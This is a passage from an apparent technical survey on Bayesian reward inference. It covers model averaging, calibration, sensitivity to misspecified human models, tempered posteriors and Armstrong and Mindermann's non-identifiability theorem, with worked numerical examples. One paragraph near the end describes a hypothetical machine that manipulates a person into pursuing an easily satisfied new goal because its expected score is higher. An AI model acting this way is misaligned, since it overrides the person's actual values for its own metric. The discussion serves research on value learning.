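The experiments used no human annotators, and the questions had reference answers against which to define a bias. Horter and colleagues also do not infer $\beta$ from the choices, so the method gives no joint posterior and no measure of uncertainty about which choices were biased. They acknowledge that letting a language model decide which stated preferences to discount risks paternalism, but defend the practice for biases that psychologists have documented experimentally. This defense is convincing for the Linda question, where one answer violates the rules of probability, but less convincing for a preference for immediate rewards, which may be a mistake or may be what the person values.

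## Averaging over several demonstrator models

The same behavior may come from a noisy person, a short-sighted one or someone with false beliefs, and it is rarely clear in advance which. To cover all these possibilities, the unknown $\phi$ can include both the choice of model and that model's settings. The learner then infers the reward under every model and averages the results.

### Model weights

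Let $M_1,\dots,M_K$ be the candidate models. The learner first calculates how probable the observed behavior is under each one, averaged over the rewards that seemed possible beforehand:

$$P(D \mid M_k) = \sum_R P(D \mid R, M_k)\,P(R \mid M_k)$$

This is the model's marginal likelihood. If a model has unknown settings of its own, such as $\beta$, the sum runs over those too. Multiplying by the model's prior probability and dividing by the total gives its weight:

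$$w_k = \frac{P(M_k)\,P(D \mid M_k)}{\sum_j P(M_j)\,P(D \mid M_j)}, \qquad P(R \mid D) = \sum_k w_k\,P(R \mid M_k, D)$$

Suppose a person chooses A over B in 70 of 100 choices, and A is worth either 1 more or 1 less than B. One model of these choices is the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 0.5$. The other adds a bias toward A, perhaps because A comes sooner, which raises the log-odds of choosing A by 1.35 regardless of its worth.

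| Model | Predicted share of A if A is better | Predicted share of A if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| No pull | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Pull toward A | 86.4% | 70.0% |

A is almost certainly better under the model without a pull, and B is almost certainly better under the model with one. The model with a pull has a marginal likelihood about 3.7 times as high, so with equal priors it gets 79% of the weight, and the averaged probability that B is better is also about 79%.

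That number depends heavily on the priors. If the learner thought beforehand that only one person in ten has such a pull, the probability that B is better would be 29%. It would be 27% if the models had equal priors but the second allowed ten equally probable strengths of pull, nine of which fitted the data badly. The marginal likelihood averages over all ten, so the strengths that fit badly lower it. This keeps a flexible model from being favored just because it can fit anything, but it also means that a casual choice of prior width can change the conclusion.

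Marginal likelihoods take extra work to compute. As Bajgar and colleagues point out, the usual sampling algorithms need the posterior only up to a constant, so they can leave out $P(D)$. This is harmless with one model, but with several, the weights depend on each model's $P(D)$. The learner must either estimate it separately for each model or let the sampler propose changes of both model and reward, and count how often it visits each model.

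Planning adds to the computation, because samplers like the one Brown and Niekum describe solve a planning problem for every proposed reward. With 10,000 proposed rewards, five discount factors and four sets of beliefs about the dynamics, covering every combination takes 200,000 solutions. Different values of $\beta$ can share these solutions. Reporting only the most probable combination of reward and model, as Wei and colleagues do, takes less computation. In the example, that combination would be a pull toward A and a preference for B, and the result would omit the 21% probability that A is better.

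### The calibration guarantee

Averaging has a strong guarantee when its assumptions hold. Suppose that people's rewards and demonstrator models really follow the joint prior, and that each person's behavior follows their model. For any observed behavior $D$, let $C(D)$ be a set of rewards to which the posterior gives 90% probability. Then the true reward $R^*$ falls in that set 90% of the time:

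$$P\big(R^* \in C(D)\big) = \sum_D P(D)\,P\big(R \in C(D) \mid D\big) = 0.9$$

The statement follows from the definition of the posterior, which is the distribution of true rewards among all the people who would produce the behavior $D$. It therefore holds for each $D$ separately and for the average over all of them. It doesn't require a large amount of data or an identifiable reward. If the behavior fits many rewards, the posterior is wide but still calibrated.

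The guarantee holds on average over people, not for each person. In the earlier example with $\beta$ equally likely to be 0.5 or 5, a learner that had seen one choice assigned a probability of 80.8% to the chosen option being better. This probability is correct on average, but it is too high for careless people ($\beta = 0.5$), who choose the better option 62.2% of the time, and too low for careful people ($\beta = 5$), who choose it 99.3% of the time.

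With so little data, the prior has to be right for the learner's confidence to match its accuracy. If nine in ten people are in fact careless, the same learner's confidence is still 80.8%, but it is right only 66.0% of the time. QVIRL's good coverage came from an experiment in which the prior was right.

More data can make up for a wrong prior if the data identify the reward. Suppose A is better for nine people in ten, but the learner assumes even odds. Its log-odds are then off by $\ln 9$, or 2.2, however many choices it sees. Each choice by a person with $\beta = 0.5$ adds an average of 0.12 to the log-odds of the right answer, so about 18 choices provide as much evidence as the prior left out. After 200 choices, the evidence averages 24, so the error of 2.2 hardly matters. A wrong prior over $\beta$ also matters less as the person's inconsistent choices reveal the true value.

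This correction fails if the prior gives the truth zero probability, or if two combinations of reward and demonstrator model predict the same behavior. In the second case, which is discussed in the next section, the posterior is only as well calibrated as the relative probabilities the prior gives the two combinations.

### When every model is wrong

Suppose the person who chose A 70 times actually values B more, but the learner has no model with a pull and averages only over $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$. None of its four combinations of reward and $\beta$ predicts a 70% share for A, so the posterior concentrates on the one that comes closest.

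The relevant measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a person takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and a model predicts $q(a)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is how far the model's average log-likelihood per choice falls below that of a perfect prediction. Over $n$ choices, a difference in divergence between two settings changes their log-odds by about $n$ times that difference.

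| Setting | Predicted share of A | Divergence from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| A better, β = 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.013 |
| B better, β = 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.213 |
| A better, β = 5 | 99.3% | 0.896 |
| B better, β = 5 | 0.7% | 2.896 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, each choice adds 0.2 to the log-odds of the wrong answer, so they reach 20 after 100 choices. At $\beta = 5$ they reach 200. Averaging over the two values can't bring the log-odds below 20, so the learner assigns at most a two-in-a-billion probability to B being better. Averaging has not helped, because the data quickly rule out $\beta = 5$ and leave nearly all the weight on one wrong model.

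A finer grid would make the answer worse. With $\beta = 0.85$ and A better, the model predicts exactly 70%, and the log-odds for A rise to 34. Because the fit is perfect, it also gives no sign that something is missing.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a similar result for reward models that learn from comparisons in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* These reward models usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option Boltzmann model with $\beta$ set to 1. The paper shows that fitting Bradley-Terry minimizes the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between people's real choice frequencies and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When the real frequencies don't follow the model, the inferred reward therefore depends on which comparisons are in the data.

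For example, suppose a person chooses A 70% of the time when it is available immediately, and 30% of the time when both options are a month away. If 80% of the questions offer A immediately, the person chooses A 62% of the time overall, and a model that ignores timing will infer that A is better. If only 20% of the questions do, the share falls to 38%, and the same model will infer that B is better. Asking more questions in the same proportions only makes the learner more confident in whichever answer it reached.

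### Which modeling errors are tolerable

Every real demonstrator model is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They consider the single reward that makes the data most probable under the assumed model, and they assume that the data would identify one reward if the model were correct.

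In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles, a small error in the demonstrator model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a demonstrator whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model for every state and reward, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. Hong and colleagues construct this demonstrator by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the dataset. In their example, the demonstrator is vastly more likely to choose from a tiny interval around the observed action when the reward has one extreme value. The interval can be so narrow that the change barely affects overall behavior, but it completely changes which reward the observed action indicates.

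A person's biases are unlikely to line up with a dataset in this way. The positive result excludes such constructions by assuming that both the true and the assumed log-probabilities of each action curve downward as functions of the reward parameters $\theta$, by at least some amount $c$. Informally, raising the reward for chocolate can't make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected error then satisfies

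$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \leq \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward and $\theta^*$ the true one. The right side averages the divergence between the real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, both at the true reward, over the states that the person visits.

In the two-option example, this kind of stability keeps the error proportional to the pull, but a large enough pull still reverses the inferred preference. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the true difference in reward is −1, and the learner may infer any difference. If the learner ignores a pull of 0.1, it infers about −0.9, which is nearly right. A pull of 1.85 makes this person take A 70% of the time, and a learner that ignores it infers +0.85.

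Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause. If the learner assumes a discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ but the person uses $\gamma^*$, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With four actions, rewards up to 1, an assumed factor of 0.95 and a true one of 0.9, this comes to 80. Predicting 99.3% for something that happens 70% of the time gives a divergence of only 0.9, so the bound establishes that the error shrinks with the bias but says little about its size.

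Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In three gridworlds, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray or discounted the future too heavily, and the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence between the real and assumed policies. The same happened in *Lunar Lander*, where the simulated players misjudged the thrusters or were still learning. To test this with human data, they trained a policy to imitate ten players and treated it as the true demonstrator. The inferred reward became more accurate as they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play toward that policy.

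The unknown reward in each of these experiments was one number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so there was little chance that a wrong model would cause one aspect of the reward to be mistaken for another. The human test also pooled ten people into one policy, so it doesn't measure how well the inference would work for any one of them.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors are harmless when the learner has unlimited data and may infer any reward function. Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, and their weaker one requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies.

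A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model meets the strict standard if and only if the person is a Boltzmann chooser, possibly with a different $\beta$. It meets the weaker standard for anyone who takes every action with positive probability and the best actions most often. Brown and Niekum's partly random demonstrator satisfies this condition wherever one action is clearly best, which is consistent with the success of a low $\beta$ in their experiment. The person with the pull toward A fails the condition because they take the worse option most often. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behavior can't tolerate any error under either standard.

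A wrong $\beta$ is tolerable only for ranking policies with unlimited data. The probabilities can still be wrong with ten observations, and the loss that Villin and colleagues calculated can still occur.

Errors in the discount factor or the believed dynamics are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that if the learner has the discount factor or the dynamics even slightly wrong, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, and at 0.5 two reward functions are almost unrelated.

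Large rewards and penalties can cancel out under one discount factor but not under another. Suppose a learner assumes a factor of 0.99, and a reward function might give a reward of 990 for entering a certain state and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. The penalty is worth 990 on entry, so the two cancel out and don't affect the behavior that the learner predicts. The learner may therefore include them in the reward function it infers. But if the correct factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980 on entry, and each visit appears to gain 10. With larger rewards and penalties, a smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

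Their third negative result is that a tiny unmodeled influence of any kind on behavior could reverse the inferred preference. Someone who chooses A 50.1% of the time and someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences.

These theorems seem to contradict Hong and colleagues' optimism. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward and measure squared distance, which can be tiny even between rewards that rank every policy in opposite order, such as a reward function multiplied by 0.001 and the negative of that product. But the two groups also study different questions. Skalse and Abate seek guarantees that hold for every reward function in a very large set, whereas Hong and colleagues' experiments vary one number in line with a typical bias. In a longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification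 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite Chan and colleagues' experiments as evidence that more accurate models can reduce the error.

A prior over rewards can remove some of the worst cases. If the learner limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the canceling rewards in the example can add only about 0.01 per visit instead of 10. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward remains among them. The theorems suggest that a learner that averages over models gains more from including several discount factors and beliefs about the dynamics than from refining a grid of $\beta$.

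### Ways to widen the posterior

A learner that expects all its models to be wrong could deliberately weaken its conclusions. A tempered posterior does this by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)^{\eta}\,P(R)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, 100 choices count as 10. In the two-option example, this affects the posterior over rewards in the same way as multiplying $\beta$ by 0.1. With more options the two operations differ, because lowering $\beta$ can change which reward fits best, while tempering weakens the evidence without changing the best fit.

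*Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) presents a way to choose $\eta$ from the data for generalized posteriors, which may replace the log-likelihood with another measure of fit. The method repeatedly gives the observations random weights and computes an interval each time. It then selects the $\eta$ for which the share of intervals containing the original estimate is close to their stated probability. Reusing posterior samples makes this much faster than sampling again for every set of weights. Sugasawa tests the method on regression and classification, not on reward inference.

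Even a perfect choice of $\eta$ would not correct the pull toward A. Sugasawa explains that, under misspecification, the calibrated interval targets the parameter with the lowest expected loss. For a likelihood, that is the parameter with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the wrong preference. At $\eta = 0.1$, the log-odds for A fall from 20 to 2, but the learner still assigns A a probability of 88%, and no positive $\eta$ would make B more probable than A.

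The calibration might not select a low $\eta$. If the 100 choices are independent and the learner can set $\beta$ to 0.85, its model correctly predicts both the 70% share and the random variation around it, so the best $\eta$ is 1. Tempering is better suited to repeated evidence. If the person made only ten real decisions and repeated each one ten times, $\eta$ should be about 0.1, provided the random weights apply to whole decisions and not to single choices.

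*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) applies the technique to finding the maximum of an unknown function, where the tempered posterior counteracts overconfidence near the best point found so far, the region where the search gathers most of its data. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) is closer to the problem here. It fits a hidden reward to pairwise comparisons and estimates how often the comparisons are reversed, choosing the power so that the posterior's width matches the variation expected between datasets. But it holds the reward at its fitted value, so its interval for the rate of reversals leaves out uncertainty about the reward.

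Horter and colleagues applied a related idea to reward learning. They describe their response-specific $\beta$ as reweighting observations by how faithfully they are likely to reflect the true reward. Unlike a single $\eta$, this reweighting can reverse a conclusion, provided the learner can tell which choices the pull affected.

Stacking, which replaces marginal likelihoods with the weights that best predict held-out choices, has a similar limitation. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$, it would give $\beta = 5$ about a fifth of the weight, because the combined prediction is then 70%. Both models still favor A, so the better prediction doesn't improve the inferred reward. If the candidates were the pull model and a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 0.85$, both would predict 70%, so no number of held-out choices could distinguish them. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)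 suggests using a validation criterion to set an unknown temperature, but leaves this to future work.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider two conflicting inferred rewards. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. At least one inference must be confidently wrong, and multiplying the likelihoods can make things worse by leaving the learner confident in a value that neither source supports. If one source puts a reward weight at 0 and the other at 10, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the product is centered on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

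Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a range of rewards between the two. It draws a random proportion, simulates that proportion of trajectories using the first reward and the rest using the second, and infers one reward that explains them all. Repeating this gives a distribution of rewards. They prove that optimizing any reward in the distribution earns at least as much true reward as optimizing the worse of the two inputs, if the agent plans with the same noise level assumed in the inference.

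To guarantee this bound, MIRD excludes some plausible rewards. The variant MIRD-IF also considers rewards that take some feature weights from one source and some from the other, which helps if each source is wrong about different features. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the methods in a toy kitchen, where flour could become pasta or dough, and dough could become cake or toast. One input reward strongly favored cake, the other strongly favored toast, and both mildly favored pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which left both cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF, it kept the flour in case both strong preferences were mistakes and pasta was best.

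This experiment tests reward inference directly, but it is small, and the experimenters mostly wrote the rewards by hand. In principle, the two inputs could be the rewards inferred under two demonstrator models. The learner would then keep both A and B open after seeing 70 choices of A, if one of the models included the pull. If both models left it out, the two inputs would agree on A, and MIRD would have no conflict to resolve.

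## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from rationality

When two combinations of reward function and demonstrator model predict the same behavior, observing that behavior cannot change their relative probability. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that any reward function can be paired with some demonstrator model to fit a person's behavior perfectly. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

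### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person would do in every state, including states that never occur. This is more information than any real learner could have. More observation would add nothing, so the learner only has to split the policy into values and rationality.

The reward function $R$ can assign any number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and the planner $p$ can be any function from reward functions to policies. The pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

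Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. The planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$ is one example. Complete knowledge of a person's behavior therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

The two-option example has only four deterministic planners:

| Planner | Choice if A is better | Choice if B is better |
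|---|---|---|
| Rational | A | B |
| Anti-rational | B | A |
| Always A | A | A |
| Always B | B | B |

Someone who takes A over B may be rational and prefer A, be anti-rational and prefer B, or always take A regardless of preference. If these three planners and a fourth that always takes B have equal prior probabilities, the probability of taking A is one half whichever option is better, so the choice provides no evidence about the reward. The same is true in larger problems if every possible planner is equally probable.

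In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

and it has no value until someone supplies the prior over planners $P(p)$. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the comparison to AI systems that learn from human choices, since someone who picks A over B may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding. But the theorem doesn't depend on Hume. It would hold just as well if a person's values were ordinary psychological facts, as long as behavior reflected them only through an unknown planner.

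### The regret bound

A learner that can't determine the reward might still look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show the limits of this with a result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents that observe a possibly corrupted version of their reward. The regret of a policy is the return it misses compared with the best policy for the true reward. For any policy $\pi$ that the learner follows,

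$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

The proof compares the reward function $R$ that has the largest gap between the best possible return $M$ and the worst possible return $m$ with its negative, $-R$. If the learner's policy earns $v$ under $R$, its regret is $M-v$. Under $-R$ every return changes sign, so the best possible return is $-m$ and the policy's regret is $v-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

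In the two-option example, choosing the worse option has a regret of 1. A learner that flips a coin has an expected regret of one half whichever option is better, and no other policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction describes the potential regret as near-maximal, but the theorem guarantees only half of the maximum. The bound also concerns the worst case, so the expected regret may still be small if the prior makes $-R$ very improbable. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, considered this part nearly identical to the earlier theorem and thought the argument about simplicity was the real contribution.

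### Three degenerate pairs

A learner cannot rely on favoring simpler explanations to exclude contrived-looking planners like the always-A planner. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy and are simple to describe, yet give an absurd account of the person.

- **A person who wants nothing.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner $p_\pi$ returns $\pi$ for every reward. The pair $(p_\pi, 0)$ is compatible because $p_\pi(0)=\pi$.
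- **A person who wants to do exactly what they do.** The reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for the action the person takes in each state and 0 for every other action. The greedy planner $p_g$ picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which is always $\pi(s)$, so $p_g(R_\pi)=\pi$.
- **A person who wants to do anything else.** The reward is $-R_\pi$, and the planner $-p_g$ picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. That action is again $\pi(s)$.

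A machine that maximized these rewards for the person would behave very differently under each one. With a zero reward, all actions would be equally good. With $R_\pi$, the machine would copy the person, mistakes included. With $-R_\pi$, it would avoid whatever the person would have done.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the pairs' simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A simplicity prior gives an object with a complexity of $K$ bits a weight of roughly $2^{-K}$.

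Suppose we have the shortest program that outputs a planner-reward pair compatible with $\pi$. We can add a few instructions that apply the planner to the reward to get $\pi$, then construct one of the degenerate pairs from $\pi$. If these instructions take at most $c$ bits, each degenerate pair has a program at most $c$ bits longer than that of the simplest compatible pair.

A similar argument applies to the reversed reward. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. Then

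$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so if $(p,R)$ is compatible, $(-p,-R)$ is too, and their complexities differ by at most $c$ bits. Someone who values their health but often gives in to temptation has a counterpart who values illness, and who plans so perversely that they eat and exercise in exactly the same way.

### How much the simplicity argument proves

These pairs are provably compatible, and the bounds on their complexity are also proven, but the bounds depend on $c$, which depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if the extra instructions fit within $c$ bits, and they acknowledge that there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair's description is the single character "0" and all the other pairs have extremely long descriptions. Switching languages changes complexities by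 at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

A difference of $c$ bits corresponds to odds of $2^c$ to 1. A simplicity prior can therefore favor the true reward or its reverse by at most 2 to 1 if $c=1$, and by up to about a million to 1 if $c=20$. The bound doesn't determine which one the prior favors. If double negation makes the reversed pair slightly longer, the prior favors the true reward. But the choice of language fixes these odds, and no observation of the person changes them.

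Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgments of what is rational, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They present this as an informal conjecture because formally defining "reasonable" would come close to solving the problem. One argument is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of information about biases. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this anchoring effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgments of rationality vary too much to be inferred directly from behavior, and that centuries of work have not produced a simple method for doing so.

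These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the alternatives. Human behavior is complex, and the degenerate pairs encode all of it, so they are complex too. If the shortest program for a person's behavior combined their real values with their real way of planning, the reasonable pair would be about as simple as any other. But a reasonable pair must also encode which parts of the behavior are mistakes. If this takes 20 bits more than encoding the behavior alone, the pair's weight falls by a factor of about a million.

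The NeurIPS reviewer raised a related objection, that an earlier draft assumed the extra complexity without justifying it, but the reviewer still expected the central claim to hold. The result about reversed rewards is more secure because it does not depend on the conjecture.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the explanation that the person wants nothing, because the planner only has to run the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favors the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it would still allow a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest.

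### Why more environments need not help

If the planner is known, observing a person in different environments can reveal a lot about their reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when the planner, dynamics and discount factor are fixed, the only ambiguity left is the kind of shift in action values that Skalse and Abate described. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that even when some of this ambiguity remains, a reward learned from sufficiently varied environments can transfer to new environments.

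When the planner is unknown, we can treat all the environments as one large environment whose states record which environment the person is in. The theorem and the degenerate pairs then apply to the person's behavior across all the environments. The argument also applies to asking people what they want, because their answers are behavior too. An anti-rational person might consistently name the option they don't want.

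To rule out a constant discount rate in the earlier choice between $100 and $110, we also had to assume that people value the money and that the planner discounts it in one of a few ways. If the reward can come from the act of choosing, a perfectly rational person may enjoy both taking $100 today and choosing $110 for next month.

Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, gives a case with less extreme explanations. A person bids for milk chocolate, described as "sweet", and dark chocolate, described as "sour". They bid more for milk chocolate, and also raise or lower their bids toward a random number that the announcer mentions beforehand. Six combinations of preferences and biases explain this behavior:

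| Underlying preference | Why bids follow the number | Effect of "sweet" and "sour" |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Anchoring bias | None |
| Milk | Enjoys naming nearby numbers | None |
| Dark | Anchoring bias | Biases the bids |
| Dark | Enjoys naming nearby numbers | Biases the bids |
| Dark | Anchoring bias | Changes the enjoyment |
| Dark | Enjoys naming nearby numbers | Changes the enjoyment |

For example, suppose a person values dark chocolate at $3 and milk chocolate at $1. If the word "sweet" adds $2 to their bid for milk and the word "sour" subtracts $2 from their bid for dark, they will bid $3 for milk and $1 for dark. Someone without this bias who values milk at $3 and dark at $1 would make the same bids.

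An experimenter could let the person choose the number. Someone who enjoys naming nearby numbers should pick a low one, to get that enjoyment at a lower price. Someone who knows they are prone to anchoring should pick the number they would have bid anyway. But a person who does this could also be rational and enjoy picking such numbers. Armstrong argues that this seems far-fetched only because we already assume that people want money and don't care about random numbers. Such experiments are still worth running, because they can separate the explanations for anyone who accepts those assumptions.

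### The $1-\varepsilon$ limit

This ambiguity limits how confident a Bayesian learner can become. In the two-option example, suppose again that A is worth either 1 more or 1 less than B, with equal probability. Suppose also that the person is anti-rational ($\beta=-0.5$) with prior probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise has $\beta=0.5$. This is the earlier problem of the annotator who answers in reverse, but with no other annotators to compare them with.

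Let $q$ be the probability that A is better according to a learner that is certain that $\beta=0.5$. A learner that allows for anti-rational people instead gets

$$P(\text{A better} \mid D) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q)$$

As the evidence accumulates in favor of A, $q$ approaches 1, and this probability approaches $1-\varepsilon$.

| Choices of A | ε = 0 | ε = 1% | ε = 10% | ε = 50% |
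|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 62.2% | 62.0% | 59.8% | 50% |
| 7 of 10 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 80.5% | 50% |
| 62 of 100 | 99.999% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 50% |
| 62.2% of unlimited choices | 100% | 99% | 90% | 50% |

The learner can tell from the choices whether the person tends to take A, but not whether they take it because they want it. The probability that the person is anti-rational stays at exactly $\varepsilon$ no matter how many choices the learner sees. Once the learner knows that the person usually takes A, its 90% confidence that A is better comes entirely from its prior 90% confidence that the person isn't anti-rational.

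The posterior can still be calibrated. If one person in ten is anti-rational, a learner that reaches 90% confidence about many people will be right about nine in ten of them, though it can't identify which tenth it is wrong about. If the actual share is one in five, it will be right only 80% of the time while remaining 90% confident, and observing more choices will never correct the error. By contrast, data eventually outweighed a wrong prior over rewards in the previous section because the demonstrator model was known.

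A small remaining probability can also matter if the learner can influence the person. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can either leave someone alone or manipulate them into pursuing a new goal. The machine assigns a low probability to the person really valuing this goal, but it can choose a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose that leaving the person alone scores 0.5 by their original values, while manipulating them scores 0.45 by those values and 1 by the new goal. If the machine assigns a 10% probability to the new goal being what the person values, the expected score from manipulation is $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.45=0.505$. This is higher than 0.5, so the machine manipulates the person.

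### Partially identified models

Statisticians call a model partially identified if unlimited data would narrow a quantity down to a set of values but not to a single one. Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, describes what happens to a Bayesian posterior in such a model. He divides the unknowns into a part $\phi_I$ that determines the distribution of the data and a part $\phi_N$ that has no further effect on it. With unlimited data, the posterior becomes

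$$P(\phi_I,\phi_N \mid D) \;\to\; \mathbb{1}[\phi_I=\phi_I^*]\;P(\phi_N \mid \phi_I^*)$$

The learner finds the true value $\phi_I^*$, and its beliefs about $\phi_N$ are those its prior already assigned to people with that value. In the two-option example, $\phi_I$ is $\beta$ times the difference in reward, and $\phi_N$ is the sign of $\beta$.

One of Gustafson's examples is a medical test with an unknown error rate. Suppose that 30% of people test positive in an unlimited sample, and that the test is right for at least 80% of those who have the condition and at least 80% of those who don't. By his formula, between 12.5% and 37.5% of people have the condition. If the minimum accuracy is instead 50% for each group, the range widens to between 0% and 60%. With no minimum accuracy, the condition could have any prevalence, just as any reward fits any policy when the planner is unrestricted.

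As Gustafson emphasizes, the calibration guarantee from the previous section still applies. For a fixed person, however, the coverage of a Bayesian interval approaches either 100% or 0% as the data grow. With $\varepsilon=10\%$, the limiting 90% set for someone who mostly takes A contains only "A is better", which is right for every ordinary person and wrong for every anti-rational one.

Data can still provide indirect evidence about the unidentified part if the prior links it to the identified part. Suppose all anti-rational people have $\beta=-0.5$, while half of ordinary people have $\beta=0.5$ and the other half $\beta=5$. With $\varepsilon=10\%$, someone who takes A 62.2% of the time has an 81.8% probability of preferring A, and someone who takes it 99.3% of the time almost certainly prefers it. The difference comes from the prior assumption that no anti-rational person is that consistent.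 In *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2011), Gustafson finds that the shape of such posteriors can be much more informative than a uniform distribution over the possible values, provided that the prior accurately describes the population.

If the prior can't be trusted this far, a learner could report only the set of possibilities. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, show how to make probability statements about that set without a prior on the partially identified quantity. In the two-option example, the learner would report that the person either wants A and is ordinary or wants B and is anti-rational. This report is accurate but doesn't help a machine decide which option to provide.

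### Excluding implausible planners

An obvious reply is that nobody considers every conceivable planner. The methods in the earlier sections allow for a noise level, a few named biases or a set of mistaken beliefs, and most exclude anti-rational people from the start. Everitt and colleagues find their own theorem unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one.

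Restrictions remove much of the ambiguity, and the next section discusses some that work, including those Shah and colleagues tested. But excluding absurd planners may leave several plausible ones. Suppose a person takes A 70% of the time. They may prefer A and have $\beta=0.85$, or they may prefer B and have $\beta=0.5$ and the pull toward immediate rewards described in the previous section. If a third of people have this pull and the others have $\beta=0.85$, a learner that observes unlimited choices will be 67% confident that A is better. The limit is again $1-\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ is now the share of people with a common human weakness, so it is hard to dismiss as negligible.

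Everitt and colleagues also show that even seemingly strong restrictions can be insufficient. They construct a class of problems in which at most two states are corrupt and the environment is easy to move around in, but a Bayesian agent that accounts for corruption can still lose nearly as much as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt and rewards between 0 and 1, its worst-case loss approaches 0.9 per step. This is compatible with calibration because the result concerns the worst problem in the class, not the average.

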